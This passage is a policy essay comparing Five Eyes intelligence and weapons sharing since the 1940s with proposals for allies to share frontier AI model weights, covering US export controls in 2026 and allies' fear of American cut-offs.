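Intelligence partners accept that a leak in one country can ruin another's operation. The Five Eyes countries took that risk for eighty years, and a common explanation is that they feared a shared enemy, first Germany and Japan and then the Soviet Union, more than they feared one another's mistakes. Sceptics of the Five Eyes comparison reply that AI does not give allies a shared enemy. Some governments worry most about China and others about criminals, and several now worry about the United States, which would supply the models.

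It is fair to say that allies in 2026 do not see a common threat. But intelligence-sharing partners often disagreed about the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and they kept sharing intelligence after it collapsed.

### From Germany and Japan to the Soviet Union

The partnership began as a response to Germany. According to the NSA, Roosevelt saw Britain's survival as vital to American security. The two countries started limited exchanges of military information while the United States was still neutral, and American officers met the British Chiefs of Staff in London on 31 August 1940, fifteen months before Pearl Harbor.

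The exchange might easily have ended with the war. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes*, the historians David Gioe, Michael Goodman and David Schaefer write that in 1943 the Americans still wanted an independent signals intelligence service in peacetime. By early 1945 they had changed their minds. Intercept stations and processing staff were expensive, budgets were about to shrink, and both sides could save money by dividing the work.

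American and British code-breakers worked on Soviet communications before their governments called the Soviet Union an enemy. *Before BOURBON*, an NSA history by Peterson, describes a small US Army section that worked on Soviet messages during the war. The section grew from five analysts in early 1943 to 75 by the time Japan surrendered. In August 1945 the Americans and British began a joint project against Soviet communications under the cover name BOURBON. Until June 1946 they restricted it to specially cleared staff because the Soviet Union was officially an ally, and allies, in Peterson's words, "were not supposed to be listening in on each other's communications".

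That restriction was still in force when the two governments signed the UKUSA Agreement in March 1946. The agreement covers foreign communications in general and names no enemy. The Soviet Union was never the alliance's only target. In 1948, according to NSA's *Beyond BOURBON* (1995), a third of American signals intelligence staff worked on the Soviet Union and two thirds on the rest of the world, although Soviet work was growing fast and took two thirds of that year's recruits.

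Sharing an enemy also did not guarantee a country a place in an intelligence alliance. France had been pivotal in breaking Enigma and kept working with Britain after the French defeat in 1940. But *French aspirations and Anglo-Saxon suspicions* (2013) finds that France was not invited to join the UKUSA Agreement, and that French leaders did not want an invitation. The British and Americans were suspicious of France, and France had ambitions of its own.

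### Quarrels among the Cold War partners

Britain and the United States agreed that the Soviet Union was dangerous but disagreed about how dangerous it was and what to do about it. *British intelligence and the Anglo-American ‘Special Relationship’ during the Cold War* (Aldrich, 1998) describes one such disagreement, after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee went to Washington and settled a joint estimate with the CIA. It reflected the British view that Soviet intercontinental missiles would not become a real threat for about three years, and President Eisenhower and the British prime minister both approved it. A CIA official then told the British privately that American agencies did not accept it. The agencies thought the Soviet Union could deploy the missiles in quantity within one or two years.

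The two governments quarrelled more bitterly over Eastern Europe, where the Americans wanted to use covert operations to free countries from Soviet control. By January 1952 the British had decided that such operations were too risky. General Omar Bradley, the most senior American officer, complained that the British paper had "an appeasement ring to it". An American official reported that the British kept reminding him that Britain was only 25 miles from the Continent. Aldrich concludes that the two countries differed less in their analysis of the Soviet system than in how vulnerable each felt.

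The United States also worked against British policy in secret. Between 1949 and 1960 it funded groups that campaigned for a federal Europe, including some in Britain, partly to make the British government more willing to join.

In autumn 1956, Britain joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, having hidden the plan from Washington. The Americans then used Britain's need for financial support to force it to withdraw. British and American code-breakers were redrafting the UKUSA Agreement that October, and it survived.

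Vietnam also divided the five. Australia and New Zealand sent troops, but Britain and Canada did not. President Johnson also failed to persuade Britain to keep its forces in Asia. In February 1968 the State Department reported that Britain had "never cut a less impressive figure in Washington's eyes". In the same report, which Aldrich found in an American archive, the department still called the two countries each other's favoured partner, citing nuclear weapons and intelligence as proof.

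Aldrich thinks that disputes over Cold War policy probably hindered intelligence cooperation more than the famous spy scandals did, so agreement about the threat mattered. But Britain and the United States kept collecting intelligence together because neither could manage alone. Agents rarely lasted long inside the Soviet Union or Communist China, and the most important codes were hard to break. In 1948 Britain, which had the larger network of stations, still intercepted most of the Soviet traffic, according to NSA. The two countries also took turns flying over Soviet territory, and when one was unwilling to risk a flight, the other supplied the photographs.

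An exchange in the late 1940s shows how much the US Air Force valued British intelligence. The head of US naval intelligence threatened to stop sending reports to the Air Force because a British officer worked in its intelligence office. General Charles Cabell, who ran that office, replied that he would rather lose the Navy's reports than Britain's.

The Engelsberg Ideas essay also recounts the view of Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, that politicians gave NSA and GCHQ officers a freer hand because they did not fully understand the technical side of the work. By contrast, political leaders are directly involved with frontier models. Presidents and prime ministers discuss them at summits, and the Commerce Secretary himself sent the letter that cut off foreign users in June 2026.

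The partners could disagree about the Soviet threat as long as each needed the other's help to watch it. For the same to hold for AI, the United States would need to want comparable help from its allies. It has some reason to want their help with cyber defence, since attackers target the same software in all five countries and an ally may notice an attack first. But it does not need a Canadian or British model the way it once needed British intercepts.

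### What kept the alliance together after 1991

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and terrorism did not become the alliance's overriding concern until September 2001. The five countries kept sharing intelligence during the ten years in between, though they had no dominant common enemy.

Dependence is part of the explanation. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Five Eyes and the Perils of an Asymmetric Alliance*, Australian officials discussing the value of Five Eyes tend to say that Australia would have to spend more on security without it. They also say that frequent contact among the five builds trust between each pair. Canada, too, receives more intelligence than it gives. Lagassé (2025), in *Kicking Canada out of Five Eyes and NORAD?*, adds that the Canadian government relies on a lot of material restricted to Canadians and Americans, which the other three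 partners could not replace.

By then, separating the agencies would also have been difficult. They had joined so much of their work that in 2013 Edward Snowden, an American contractor, was able to take tens of thousands of secret British documents without visiting GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham.

The 1990s are good evidence that an established intelligence partnership can survive the loss of its main enemy. Habit, money and dependence all favoured continuing it, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Civil wars and the spread of nuclear weapons also gave the agencies new targets.

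The survival of Five Eyes after the Cold War is stronger evidence that an intelligence alliance can continue without a common enemy than that countries could start one without an enemy. Its founders, the United States and Britain, built their trust during a world war, when each badly needed the other to succeed. An arrangement to share frontier models would begin without that shared need. The five governments could save years by using existing security clearances and liaison offices. But they would be taking on a new kind of risk, so their decision would be more like founding the alliance in the 1940s than continuing it in the 1990s.

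### Four fears about AI

When governments talk about the threat from AI, they may mean at least four things: China's progress, misuse by criminals and hostile states, loss of control over AI systems, and dependence on the United States. Each fear leads to a different view of who should have the models.

A government that mainly fears China's progress has a reason to supply its allies with American models and to keep the weights away from Chinese spies. American officials stress this fear most, and the other four Five Eyes governments share it to different degrees. Vucetic and Ben Jaffel note that participants in Five Eyes discussions now call China an "existential threat" and an "epoch-defining challenge". But about five years ago New Zealand's government objected to the "Five Eyes-ization" of its China policy, and more recently Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, went to Beijing to look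 for new opportunities, partly because of pressure from President Trump. Washington both competes and negotiates with China. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would resume their talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

Misuse by criminals and hostile states is the easiest threat for the five to agree on. They have already suffered attacks such as WannaCry, and Google has reported that a criminal group used AI to find a flaw in its software. This threat is a reason both to give models to the people who defend hospitals and power stations and to control the weights tightly.

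Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Rivals as well as allies worry about this. In November 2023 China joined the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in a declaration at Bletchley Park that listed unintended problems of control among the risks of frontier AI. A government that takes the danger seriously may not want more copies of a powerful model anywhere, even in an allied country. The Trump administration has been less receptive to such concerns. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes its rebuke of the European Union for putting safety ahead of innovation.

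The fourth fear is dependence on the United States. Chatham House warned in June that most governments, central banks and organisations could come to depend on American companies for their cyber security. Brookings extends the worry to industry, health, culture and politics, and to dependence on Chinese as well as American AI. A government with this fear wants a model that nobody in Washington can switch off. Unlike the other three fears, which give an ally reasons to work with the United States, this one is a reason to keep some distance.

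### What the five governments have said together

The best evidence for a common view comes from two documents. In the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), dated 22 June, six officials from the five countries warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated, and said they expected frontier models to exceed within months what industry was prepared for. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the message to Canadian organisations two days later.

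The six officials agreed on both the danger and how to respond to it, unlike the British and Americans over Eastern Europe in 1952. But they were writing about cyber attacks, and they named no hostile state and did not mention loss of control. They advised business leaders to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems and limit who can reach critical ones, and acknowledged that none of these measures was new.

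Governments could endorse all of this without giving one another anything. Two of the six signatories worked for American agencies. Ten days before they signed, the US government had banned foreign use of Anthropic's two newest models, including in the other four signatories' countries.

The second document, from the Five Country Ministerial (2026), goes further. The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the same countries held this annual meeting in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. They said that AI was amplifying the activities of hostile states, again without naming any, and that terrorists and fraudsters were using it too. They promised closer work with industry, including "enabling timely access to frontier models to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security".

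The wording is much looser than an American promise, though an ally could read it as one. The promise of access is part of a commitment about working with companies. The ministers did not say who would receive access, how soon or in what form, and they said nothing about weights. They also do not run American export controls. Within about a month, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which suggests it did not regard the Sydney text as binding.

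The ministers may have done more useful work in their less prominent discussions about which characteristics of a model should bring extra government scrutiny. They also compared lessons from each country's AI emergency exercises. Agreeing on what makes a model dangerous would make it easier for the five countries to decide who may have it.

Communiqués of this kind are common, and the Engelsberg Ideas essay cautions that meetings and statements under the Five Eyes name usually have little effect on signals intelligence. But it also describes them as showing a general trend towards closer coordination. The two documents of 2026 fit both observations, since they show a real common concern about misuse but commit nobody to sharing a model.

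Opinion polls would add little to this evidence. The public had no say in the original alliance because both governments kept it secret. In the 1960s the NSA and GCHQ pressed the publisher of David Kahn's history *The Codebreakers* until Kahn removed three paragraphs about their collaboration. Voters who tell a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of their jobs or their children's schoolwork. Their answers would not show whether their government trusts an American model or what its intelligence service fears.

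### Access as a favour

Washington has increasingly treated access to models as something allies must earn. When Washington lifted the June ban, Axios reported that the White House now judged allies by how much they could help the United States win the AI race. That was the reporters' summary, not official policy, but events supported it. The European Union and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs, while the White House was restricting their access to the best models.

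Five Eyes membership did not determine who got access to frontier AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Britain, a Five Eyes member, was among the few countries that could test Claude Mythos early on. But OpenAI offered its specialised cyber model to the European Commission, which is not part of Five Eyes. Access depended on what a company wanted and what Washington would allow at the time.

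Canada has had the most reason to worry. On 3 February 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, Howard Lutnick told Canada's finance minister that Trump was considering removing Canada from Five Eyes, according to a New York Times report of 7 March cited by Lagassé. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025) noted a Financial Times report from late February that Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to Trump, had proposed the same thing. Navarro denied it and called the story "nonsense", according to the Washington Examiner's *Navarro backs Canada’s membership to Five Eyes alliance after conflicting report*.

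These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and Canada is still a member. But Lutnick also controls the export of American models, and he barred foreigners from Anthropic's in June 2026. If the account of his call is right, he had already used intelligence sharing as a bargaining tool in a trade dispute.

The pressure has continued. The Washington Post's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026) reported in November that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a memo imposing new limits on military ties with Canada. American senators said that the memo mainly discouraged informal contact, such as attending the same conferences without permission, and one of them expected a "negligible impact". The Pentagon said that intelligence sharing would continue as before. But an official from one of the five countries said that the Americans had shared less over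 the past year, though they had given no formal notice of a change.

Limits on informal contact could do more damage than the senators expected. Officers who meet less often have fewer chances to build the professional trust that Vucetic and Ben Jaffel describe, and the alliance may become less able to withstand the next political quarrel.

A leaked Pentagon memo suggested that the White House had also threatened to stop supporting British sovereignty over the Falkland Islands because Britain showed no enthusiasm for the American attack on Iran. Kissinger tried something similar in 1973, when he demanded a suspension of signals intelligence exchange with Britain over its policies in Europe and the Middle East. The new element for Canada is that the president making such threats has also said repeatedly that the country should become the 51st American state.

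### Plans for models of their own

Allies have begun to protect themselves from American pressure. Canada is building intelligence ties outside Five Eyes as it reconsiders how much it can rely on Washington's assessments, according to *Carney's Quiet Push to Diversify Canada's Intelligence Ties* (Greenspon, 2026). In AI, several middle powers are funding their own models and data centres.

Brookings describes the largest of these efforts. Japan's Noetra project, with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. South Korea supports competing teams of companies. Its science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese models. In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping to attract another €20 billion from private investors. By comparison,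 five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

These plans are imperfect evidence of fear, because governments also want jobs, models that work well in their own languages and a share of a growing industry. The plans also do not remove American influence. Noetra intends to use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia, so the US government could still restrict its supply.

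Some of the fear is explicit, though. Axios reported in June that the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its Fugu Ultra system as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The system switches between publicly available models, many of them American, so that its users do not depend on any single one.

A country might pay for a second-rate model even if it thinks a cut-off is unlikely, because the cut-off could come when it most needs a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model costs 2 a month to maintain and is worth 6 in any month when the American one is unavailable. Paying for it then makes sense only if the chance of a cut-off in a given month is above one in three. But if a cut-off would come during a crisis, when a working model is worth ten times as much, the model is worth 60 and paying for it makes sense if the chance is above one in thirty.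 The June 2026 ban lasted 18 days, or about one day in twenty that year.

Washington may object even to such modest insurance. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, saying that governments could not combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was apparently a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft did not name China, and its wording could also cover a joint project between Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send it.

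### When the supplier is also feared

The five governments disagree little about the misuse of AI, and their differences over China are no greater than those between Britain and the United States over the Soviet Union in the 1950s. On these two threats, the contrast with the Cold War is smaller than sceptics suggest. Agreement about loss of control of AI is harder to judge, because the five have no written common position. The large difference from the Cold War is allies' fear of the United States. It put severe pressure on New Zealand in the 1980s, but no American president proposed annexing New Zealand, as President Trump has proposed for Canada.

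During the Cold War, each partner also gained when the other became stronger, because a better GCHQ sent better intercepts to the NSA. If the United States sees AI as a race it wants to lead, it gains less from its allies' progress and has less reason to help them get better at AI. Officials told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped to explain the urgency of the June warning, even though Japan is an American ally.

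Fear of the supplier also leads allies and the United States to prefer different kinds of sharing. An ally that expects an American cut-off wants the weights, because hosted access can disappear in an evening, as it did on 12 June. The United States prefers to provide hosted access, and it has more reason to insist on this when relations are bad, which is also when the ally most wants its own copy.

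Losing access to American intelligence would be a milder problem for Canada than losing access to a hosted American model, because Canada would keep what it had already read. If it had built the defence of its power grid around the model, a cut-off would leave the grid less protected that same day.

An agreement that required notice before any suspension would help an ally whose disputes with Washington are about trade or foreign policy, because the ally would have time to switch to another model. The agreement would be less help to a Canadian government that takes talk of annexation seriously, because that government would have to assume that Washington might break it when Canada needed it most.

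## Has Five Eyes shared capabilities as well as reports?

The Five Eyes countries have exchanged code-breaking machines, search software and hacking tools as well as reports. Defenders of the Five Eyes comparison can therefore object that sceptics are unfair when they compare model weights only with the alliance's reports, as they usually do. Sharing a copy of a model's weights might be only a larger version of what the five countries have done for decades.

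The objection is largely right that Five Eyes has shared capabilities as well as reports. But the alliance's founders kept more freedom to withhold their methods than their intelligence, and within months of signing their agreement, the United States stopped sharing atomic bomb technology.

### Products and methods in the UKUSA Agreement

The draft of 1 November 1945, released by NSA, covers "products" in clause 3 and "methods and techniques" in clause 4. Both clauses make exchange "unrestricted on all work undertaken" by default. A party can exclude a product only if the other agrees, but it can decide on its own to withhold information about a method "when its special interests so require", as long as it notifies the other party. The notice must describe the withheld information well enough to convey its significance, though the withholding party judges how much description is enough.

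The text the two sides signed on 5 March 1946 kept both rules. The 1955 version still made the exchange of methods the default, according to Lawfare's *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*. The agreement now in force is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether either government still has to give notice.

"Products" in the agreement meant more than finished reports. Clause 3 covers the results of six kinds of work, including collecting messages, capturing documents and equipment, and cryptanalysis (breaking codes and ciphers). Cryptanalysis can produce a reconstructed codebook, which lets a partner that receives it read any message in that code, even messages that the partner that shared it has never seen. So the founders promised each other some capabilities on the same firm terms as translations. A codebook is a narrow capability, though, because it works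 against one code and only until the other side replaces it.

Model weights are much broader than a codebook and fit better under clause 4. Under the founders' terms, Britain could expect to receive an American model by default, but the United States could withhold it without Britain's consent. Anyone citing the agreement as a precedent for sharing weights has to accept that it includes this right of refusal.

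The duty to give notice would still have some value to an ally. The United States would have to tell Britain that it was withholding a model and roughly what the model could do. Britain has no right to that information today. Its AI Security Institute sees unreleased American models only through voluntary arrangements, which the White House interrupted in September 2026.

### Why the negotiators wrote two clauses

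Britain had asked for more. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945) recorded that Britain's Sir Edward Travis opened the talks on 15 October by proposing a complete "partnership". Each side could keep a few purely "domestic" problems to itself, but these would be "open reservations" that both sides knew about and accepted. Rear Admiral Joseph Redman, who chaired the American board, told his staff that the board's general policy was complete coordination.

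Two weeks later Redman was more cautious. According to the minutes of 1 November (Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board, 1945), the negotiators compared three versions of the clauses, all of which let either party decide to withhold methods without giving notice. They chose the version by Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park analyst and later the official historian of British wartime intelligence. He had arranged the clauses to put the most weight on unrestricted exchange.

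Captain Joseph Wenger of the US Navy wanted the firm promise to cover only the results of code-breaking on current problems. He wanted to exclude methods, particularly those from work that was not current or not yet producing intelligence. General Preston Corderman, who ran the US Army's code-breaking, warned that technicians would find the distinction confusing because methods are also results of code-breaking. Travis replied that London had authorised him to arrange "complete (100%) collaboration" and that any exception could only cause suspicion. He accepted the exception for methods but said he would have to refer it to London.

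Corderman also suggested weakening the promise on products so that notice would be enough there too, because the two sides might not always agree on what to exclude. The meeting rejected this and kept the requirement for agreement, so the difference between the two clauses was deliberate.

According to the minutes, the meeting approved Hinsley's clauses as written, but the draft of the same date contains the new duty to give notice. The minutes do not show who added it. The duty restored half of what Travis had asked for in October, because Britain would know about each reservation, though it could not prevent one.

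The negotiators also did not specify which "special interests" might justify withholding a method. One plausible reason for withholding one is that it may work against many other ciphers, perhaps including the partner's own, while a decrypted telegram reveals only one message. Model weights are similarly sensitive because the owner cannot foresee everything a recipient might do with them.

Some reports were harder to share than codebreaking methods. Travis said in October that Britain would supply the decrypted messages but that its ministries' evaluations of them would not be fully available. The State-Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1946), which had replaced the earlier American board, discussed a similar limit on 15 February. Two of its members had assured Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, that the exchange would cover only intercepted traffic and technical material,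 not the State Department's own reports.

The same officials also expected to keep British liaison officers out of some American operations, and a British negotiator had appeared willing to accept this. Liaison mattered because visitors could learn techniques and take that knowledge home. The draft *Regulations for the Coordination of British-U.S. Cryptanalysis, Traffic Analysis, and Associated Techniques* (1946) listed personnel among the subjects of exchange, along with intelligence, technical products and methods.

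### Machines in wartime

The Americans who visited Bletchley Park in February 1941 brought a machine as well as information. American code-breakers had built their own version of the Japanese Purple cipher machine by working out how it behaved, without ever seeing one. With a copy of this version, the British could read Japanese diplomatic messages whenever they had the daily settings. The United States could not have disabled that copy from Washington, and sharing it did not make the American machines less effective.

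The British were more guarded about the bombe, the machine they used to find Enigma's daily settings. They told their visitors about it but did not give them one. Their position changed after the German navy introduced its four-rotor Enigma in February 1942. A British bombe took up to about 20 minutes to test one arrangement of three rotors. The fourth rotor had 26 positions, so the same search would have taken up to nearly nine hours. Britain needed faster machines and was struggling to build them.

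In the summer of 1942 Bletchley Park showed US Navy officers how the bombe worked and supplied technical drawings. The Navy then hired the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, to build the Navy's own faster design, which could complete a four-rotor search in about 20 minutes. The first machines were running by mid-1943, and the company built about 120 in all. The Navy took over most of the work on submarine messages and used its spare machines on other German ciphers. Bletchley Park sent the Navy problems by cable and received the answers the same way.

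Britain gave up control of a method and got more machine time in return, because the Americans had the factories to build many bombes. An AI developer would gain much less by giving Canada or New Zealand a copy of its weights, unless the ally let it use spare computing power. Bletchley Park could also use the American machines without possessing them, by exchanging problems and answers by cable, which resembles hosted access to an AI model.

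The British were less willing to help the US Army attack Enigma independently, because they feared that a second centre would make a leak more likely. The dispute became serious in early 1943 and ended that spring with a division of labour. Britain kept the lead on German army and air force ciphers, the US Army took the lead on Japanese ones, and American staff went to work at Bletchley Park. The documents NSA released include an agreement of 10 June 1943 on this "special intelligence". The US Army received the intelligence and could see how the British produced it, while Britain avoided a second centre.

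The Americans also withheld SIGABA, their best cipher machine, which they considered too secret to show even to the British. The two countries still needed to exchange secure messages, so they built adapters that let SIGABA and its British counterpart, Typex, work with a common system, introduced in late 1943. Allied ships could then exchange messages in the same cipher, although the British had not seen inside SIGABA.

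### XKeyscore and shared hacking tools

XKeyscore, an NSA program for searching intercepted internet traffic, is a closer parallel to weights because it is software. The Guardian revealed it in July 2013, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to a 2008 NSA presentation, it ran on more than 700 servers at about 150 sites around the world. Analysts could use it to search stored emails, chats and browsing records, or to find people by their behaviour, such as using a particular kind of encryption. It ran on ordinary Linux servers, so a partner that received it could install it at its own listening stations. Other leaked documents show that agencies in all five countries used it.

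The NSA gained something from each installation. Sites could be linked, so an analyst in one agency could search traffic collected by another. Germany's domestic intelligence service, which is outside Five Eyes, received the program in 2013. In return, according to terms Die Zeit published in 2015, it agreed to share data relevant to the NSA's work as far as possible. The NSA thus traded a tool for intelligence it could use immediately, whereas a company that gave away its weights would not automatically receive what others produced with them.

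The five agencies also shared hacking tools. A Canadian presentation among Snowden's documents describes a platform called WARRIORPRIDE as a common framework for all five. Agencies could add plug-ins (small programs for particular jobs) and use one another's. In January 2015 Der Spiegel published the code of a plug-in that recorded what a victim typed. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that it matched a component of Regin, spyware that investigators had already linked to the break-in at Belgacom. If Regin was built on WARRIORPRIDE, as the match suggests, agencies that had contributed to the platform may have helped one partner spy on a company in an allied country without choosing that target.

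The leaked documents reveal little about the conditions attached to WARRIORPRIDE, but the general rules between the United States and Britain for secret material are better known. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes four conditions from their 1961 exchange of letters. The recipient must not pass secret information to a third government without approval, must protect it about as well as the sender does, must use it only for the purpose given, and must respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets. An annex on contractors defines secret material as "everything regardless of its physical character or makeup", which is broad enough to include a disk of software.

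Three of these conditions would work for model weights without changes. The limit on what the recipient may use them for would be harder to apply. A list of radar frequencies has a few obvious uses, but an ally that received a model for translating intercepts could also use it to write malware, and the owner would not know.

Partners have also shared capabilities by running them together. The United States controls surveillance satellites from Pine Gap, a base in central Australia that the two countries operate jointly. Privacy International says that the two governments extended the arrangement in 1998 for ten years, after which it would continue until terminated. Australia has staff inside the base and benefits from what the satellites collect, but it would have no satellites of its own if the arrangement ended.

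Five Eyes has therefore shared durable, easily copied software as well as facts. Some of this software could do damage in the wrong hands, as the NSA's own tools did after the Shadow Brokers leak.

### The same ally and a different secret

However, the United States stopped sharing atomic weapons information with Britain soon after the two countries agreed to share intelligence. They had pooled their work on the atomic bomb during the war. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on how to collaborate, and in September 1944 they signed a note promising "full collaboration" after Japan's defeat. But on 1 August 1946, less than five months after the two countries signed the UKUSA Agreement, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made it illegal to share information about atomic weapons with any other country, including Britain.

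Neither the ally nor the likely adversary changed in those 149 days, but other things besides the secret differed, so 1946 is not a clean natural experiment.

Soviet spying is a weak explanation for the split. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of a spy ring that included the British physicist Alan Nunn May. British police arrested May on 4 March 1946, and Britain and the United States still signed the UKUSA Agreement the next day. The scandal helped the members of Congress who wanted tighter secrecy about the bomb, so it may have mattered more in public politics than among code-breakers.

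Congress's involvement was a larger difference. Everyone knew about the bomb after Hiroshima, and Congress spent months debating who should control atomic energy. Most members did not know what Roosevelt had promised at Quebec. Senator Brian McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later told Churchill that he would have acted differently if he had known. The code-breakers, by contrast, worked in secret and wanted Congress to learn as little as possible. At the meeting of 15 October 1945, an American captain reassured the British that the Navy was trying to keep its sources from being exposed in the congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor. The State-Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board was waiting for only one official's consent, which J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI gave in February 1946.

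Britain also had more to offer in intelligence than in atomic weapons. Its listening stations covered parts of the world that American ones did not. But the United States had working bombs and the plants to make more, while Britain had neither. British help in securing uranium ore had some value, and in January 1948 the two governments made a limited arrangement that gave the Americans more of the ore and the British some technical information, though none on how to build weapons.

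Talks on fuller cooperation began in 1949 and collapsed after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950. Yet that same year, the State Department's *Policy Statement Regarding U.S.–U.K. Exchange of Classified Military Information* promised "full and frank interchange" of secret military information and intelligence. It excluded a limited number of declared fields, and either government could add newly developed ones by notifying the other. This applied to weapons the rule that the founders had written for code-breaking methods. The statement also provided for the sharing of information on guided missiles to resume at once, so the bomb was not the only capability the United States had held back.

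Nuclear cooperation then returned in stages. Britain built its first atomic bomb without American help and tested it in October 1952. Congress loosened the law in 1954, which made possible the *Agreement for Co-operation Regarding Atomic Information for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1955). In it the two governments said they believed they could exchange such information "without threat to the security of either country". The agreement helped them plan and train for atomic war but did not cover warhead design.

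Full cooperation did not begin until 1958. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and in November Britain tested a hydrogen bomb that worked largely as intended. Congress amended the Act the following summer, and the two governments signed a new agreement on 3 July 1958. The amended Act allowed the United States to exchange the most sensitive design information only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and only Britain qualified. Britain soon adapted an American warhead design for its own bombs.

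The danger of the bomb clearly mattered, since Congress banned sharing nuclear weapons information but no one there proposed a ban on sending decrypted telegrams to London. But the danger limited sharing through a law, which Britain overcame partly by acquiring the weapon itself. By 1958 Britain already had a hydrogen bomb, and the United States was deciding whether to help it build better ones.

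Government decisions about frontier models resemble those about nuclear weapons more than those about signals intelligence. The public knows the models exist, legislators argue over them and companies lobby about them, so a few trusted officials could not arrange an exchange in secret the way the code-breakers did. The 1958 condition would also discourage most allies. If Washington shared its best weights only with countries that had made substantial progress on their own frontier models, New Zealand would be excluded and Britain might be too. An ally could meet the condition by building a strong model, but it would then need the American one less.

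In one respect, weights are less dangerous than the nuclear parallel suggests, because they lose their value sooner. The United States expected its monopoly of the bomb to last for years, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. A frontier model's lead over freely available models currently lasts for months, so a twelve-year ban would outlast the value of any model it covered.

### A fighter with software that its buyers cannot rewrite

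Belfield models his tiers of allied access on the F-35 fighter, an example of how the United States shares a modern weapon that is built by a company, Lockheed Martin, and controlled by software. Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined the United States in paying for the aircraft's development.

Britain contributed the most of the eight partners and wanted to be able to maintain and modify its aircraft itself. In March 2006 a British defence minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 without the necessary technology. Two months later President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft. But in 2009 an official on the American side of the programme told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code, the human-readable form that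 programmers need in order to change the software.

Partners can still adapt some of the data the F-35 uses. Each aircraft carries mission data files, which help it recognise the radars and missiles it may meet. British and Australian staff prepare and update the files for their own aircraft, but they do this at a laboratory on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and cannot rewrite the program that uses the files.

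This gives the United States a gradual form of control. In March 2025, after Washington cut off intelligence to Ukraine, several buyers of the F-35 worried that it contained a hidden switch that could ground it. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was none. An ally that lost American support could probably keep flying for a while, but it would run short of spare parts, and its aircraft would become worse at recognising new threats. The owner of a shared model would have only part of this leverage, because it could withhold improvements but the weights it had already shared would not wear out.

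The United States has used its control over the F-35 most decisively before delivery. It removed Turkey from the programme in July 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, which American officials feared would help Russia learn to detect the aircraft. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion and its industry made parts for the F-35, but none of its jets had left the United States. If Turkey had already had a squadron at home, Washington could have stopped supporting the jets but could not have taken them back.

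The F-35 programme also shows that allies will accept limits on a weapon they badly want. They paid billions of dollars for an aircraft whose software they cannot change. But the United States could count on allies being unable to make extra F-35s from the ones they received. It could not count on this with model weights, because anyone who can read the file can copy it.

### The nearest case

The table compares these cases with a transfer of model weights. "Power to withdraw" means what the supplier can do after delivering the item.

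| Case | Durability | Copyability | Ownership | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed codebook | Until the other side changes its code | Easy | Government | None over the copy |
| Bombe design, 1942 | Until the other side changes its cipher machine | Easy to copy the drawings, hard to build the machine | British government | None over the knowledge |
| XKeyscore | Years, if someone keeps updating it | Easy for a partner with its own servers | NSA | Can stop updates and cut links to other sites |
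| WARRIORPRIDE | Until defenders learn to detect it | Easy | The five agencies | Can stop contributing updates |
| Warhead design, 1958 | Decades | Easy to copy the design, hard to build the weapon | US government | None over the knowledge |
| F-35 | Decades, with parts and updates | Very hard | Lockheed Martin builds it, and the US government controls exports | Strong but gradual |
| Model weights | Ability lasts, but the lead lasts months | Easy for anyone who can read the file | Usually a company | Can refuse the next model |

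Of the cases in the table, XKeyscore is the most similar to sharing model weights. Partners ran this complex software on their own machines with their own data, and an installed copy would not stop working just because the NSA stopped updating it. The NSA accepted this loss of control in all four partner countries and in Germany, which is outside Five Eyes. The main difference is ownership, since XKeyscore was the NSA's own program and the agency could give it away without asking a company or its investors.

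XKeyscore was also safer to share because it searches traffic that someone has already intercepted, so a criminal who stole it would need access to cables or satellites before it was much use. A state with that access probably has its own search software. A thief with a frontier model and enough processors could use it immediately for hacking or weapons research. In that respect, weights are more like WARRIORPRIDE, a dangerous tool that the five agencies trusted one another with. But each agency already had its own hackers and could contribute to the platform, whereas most of the allies that want American weights have no comparable model to offer.

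## Can a model be shared without handing over a lasting capability?

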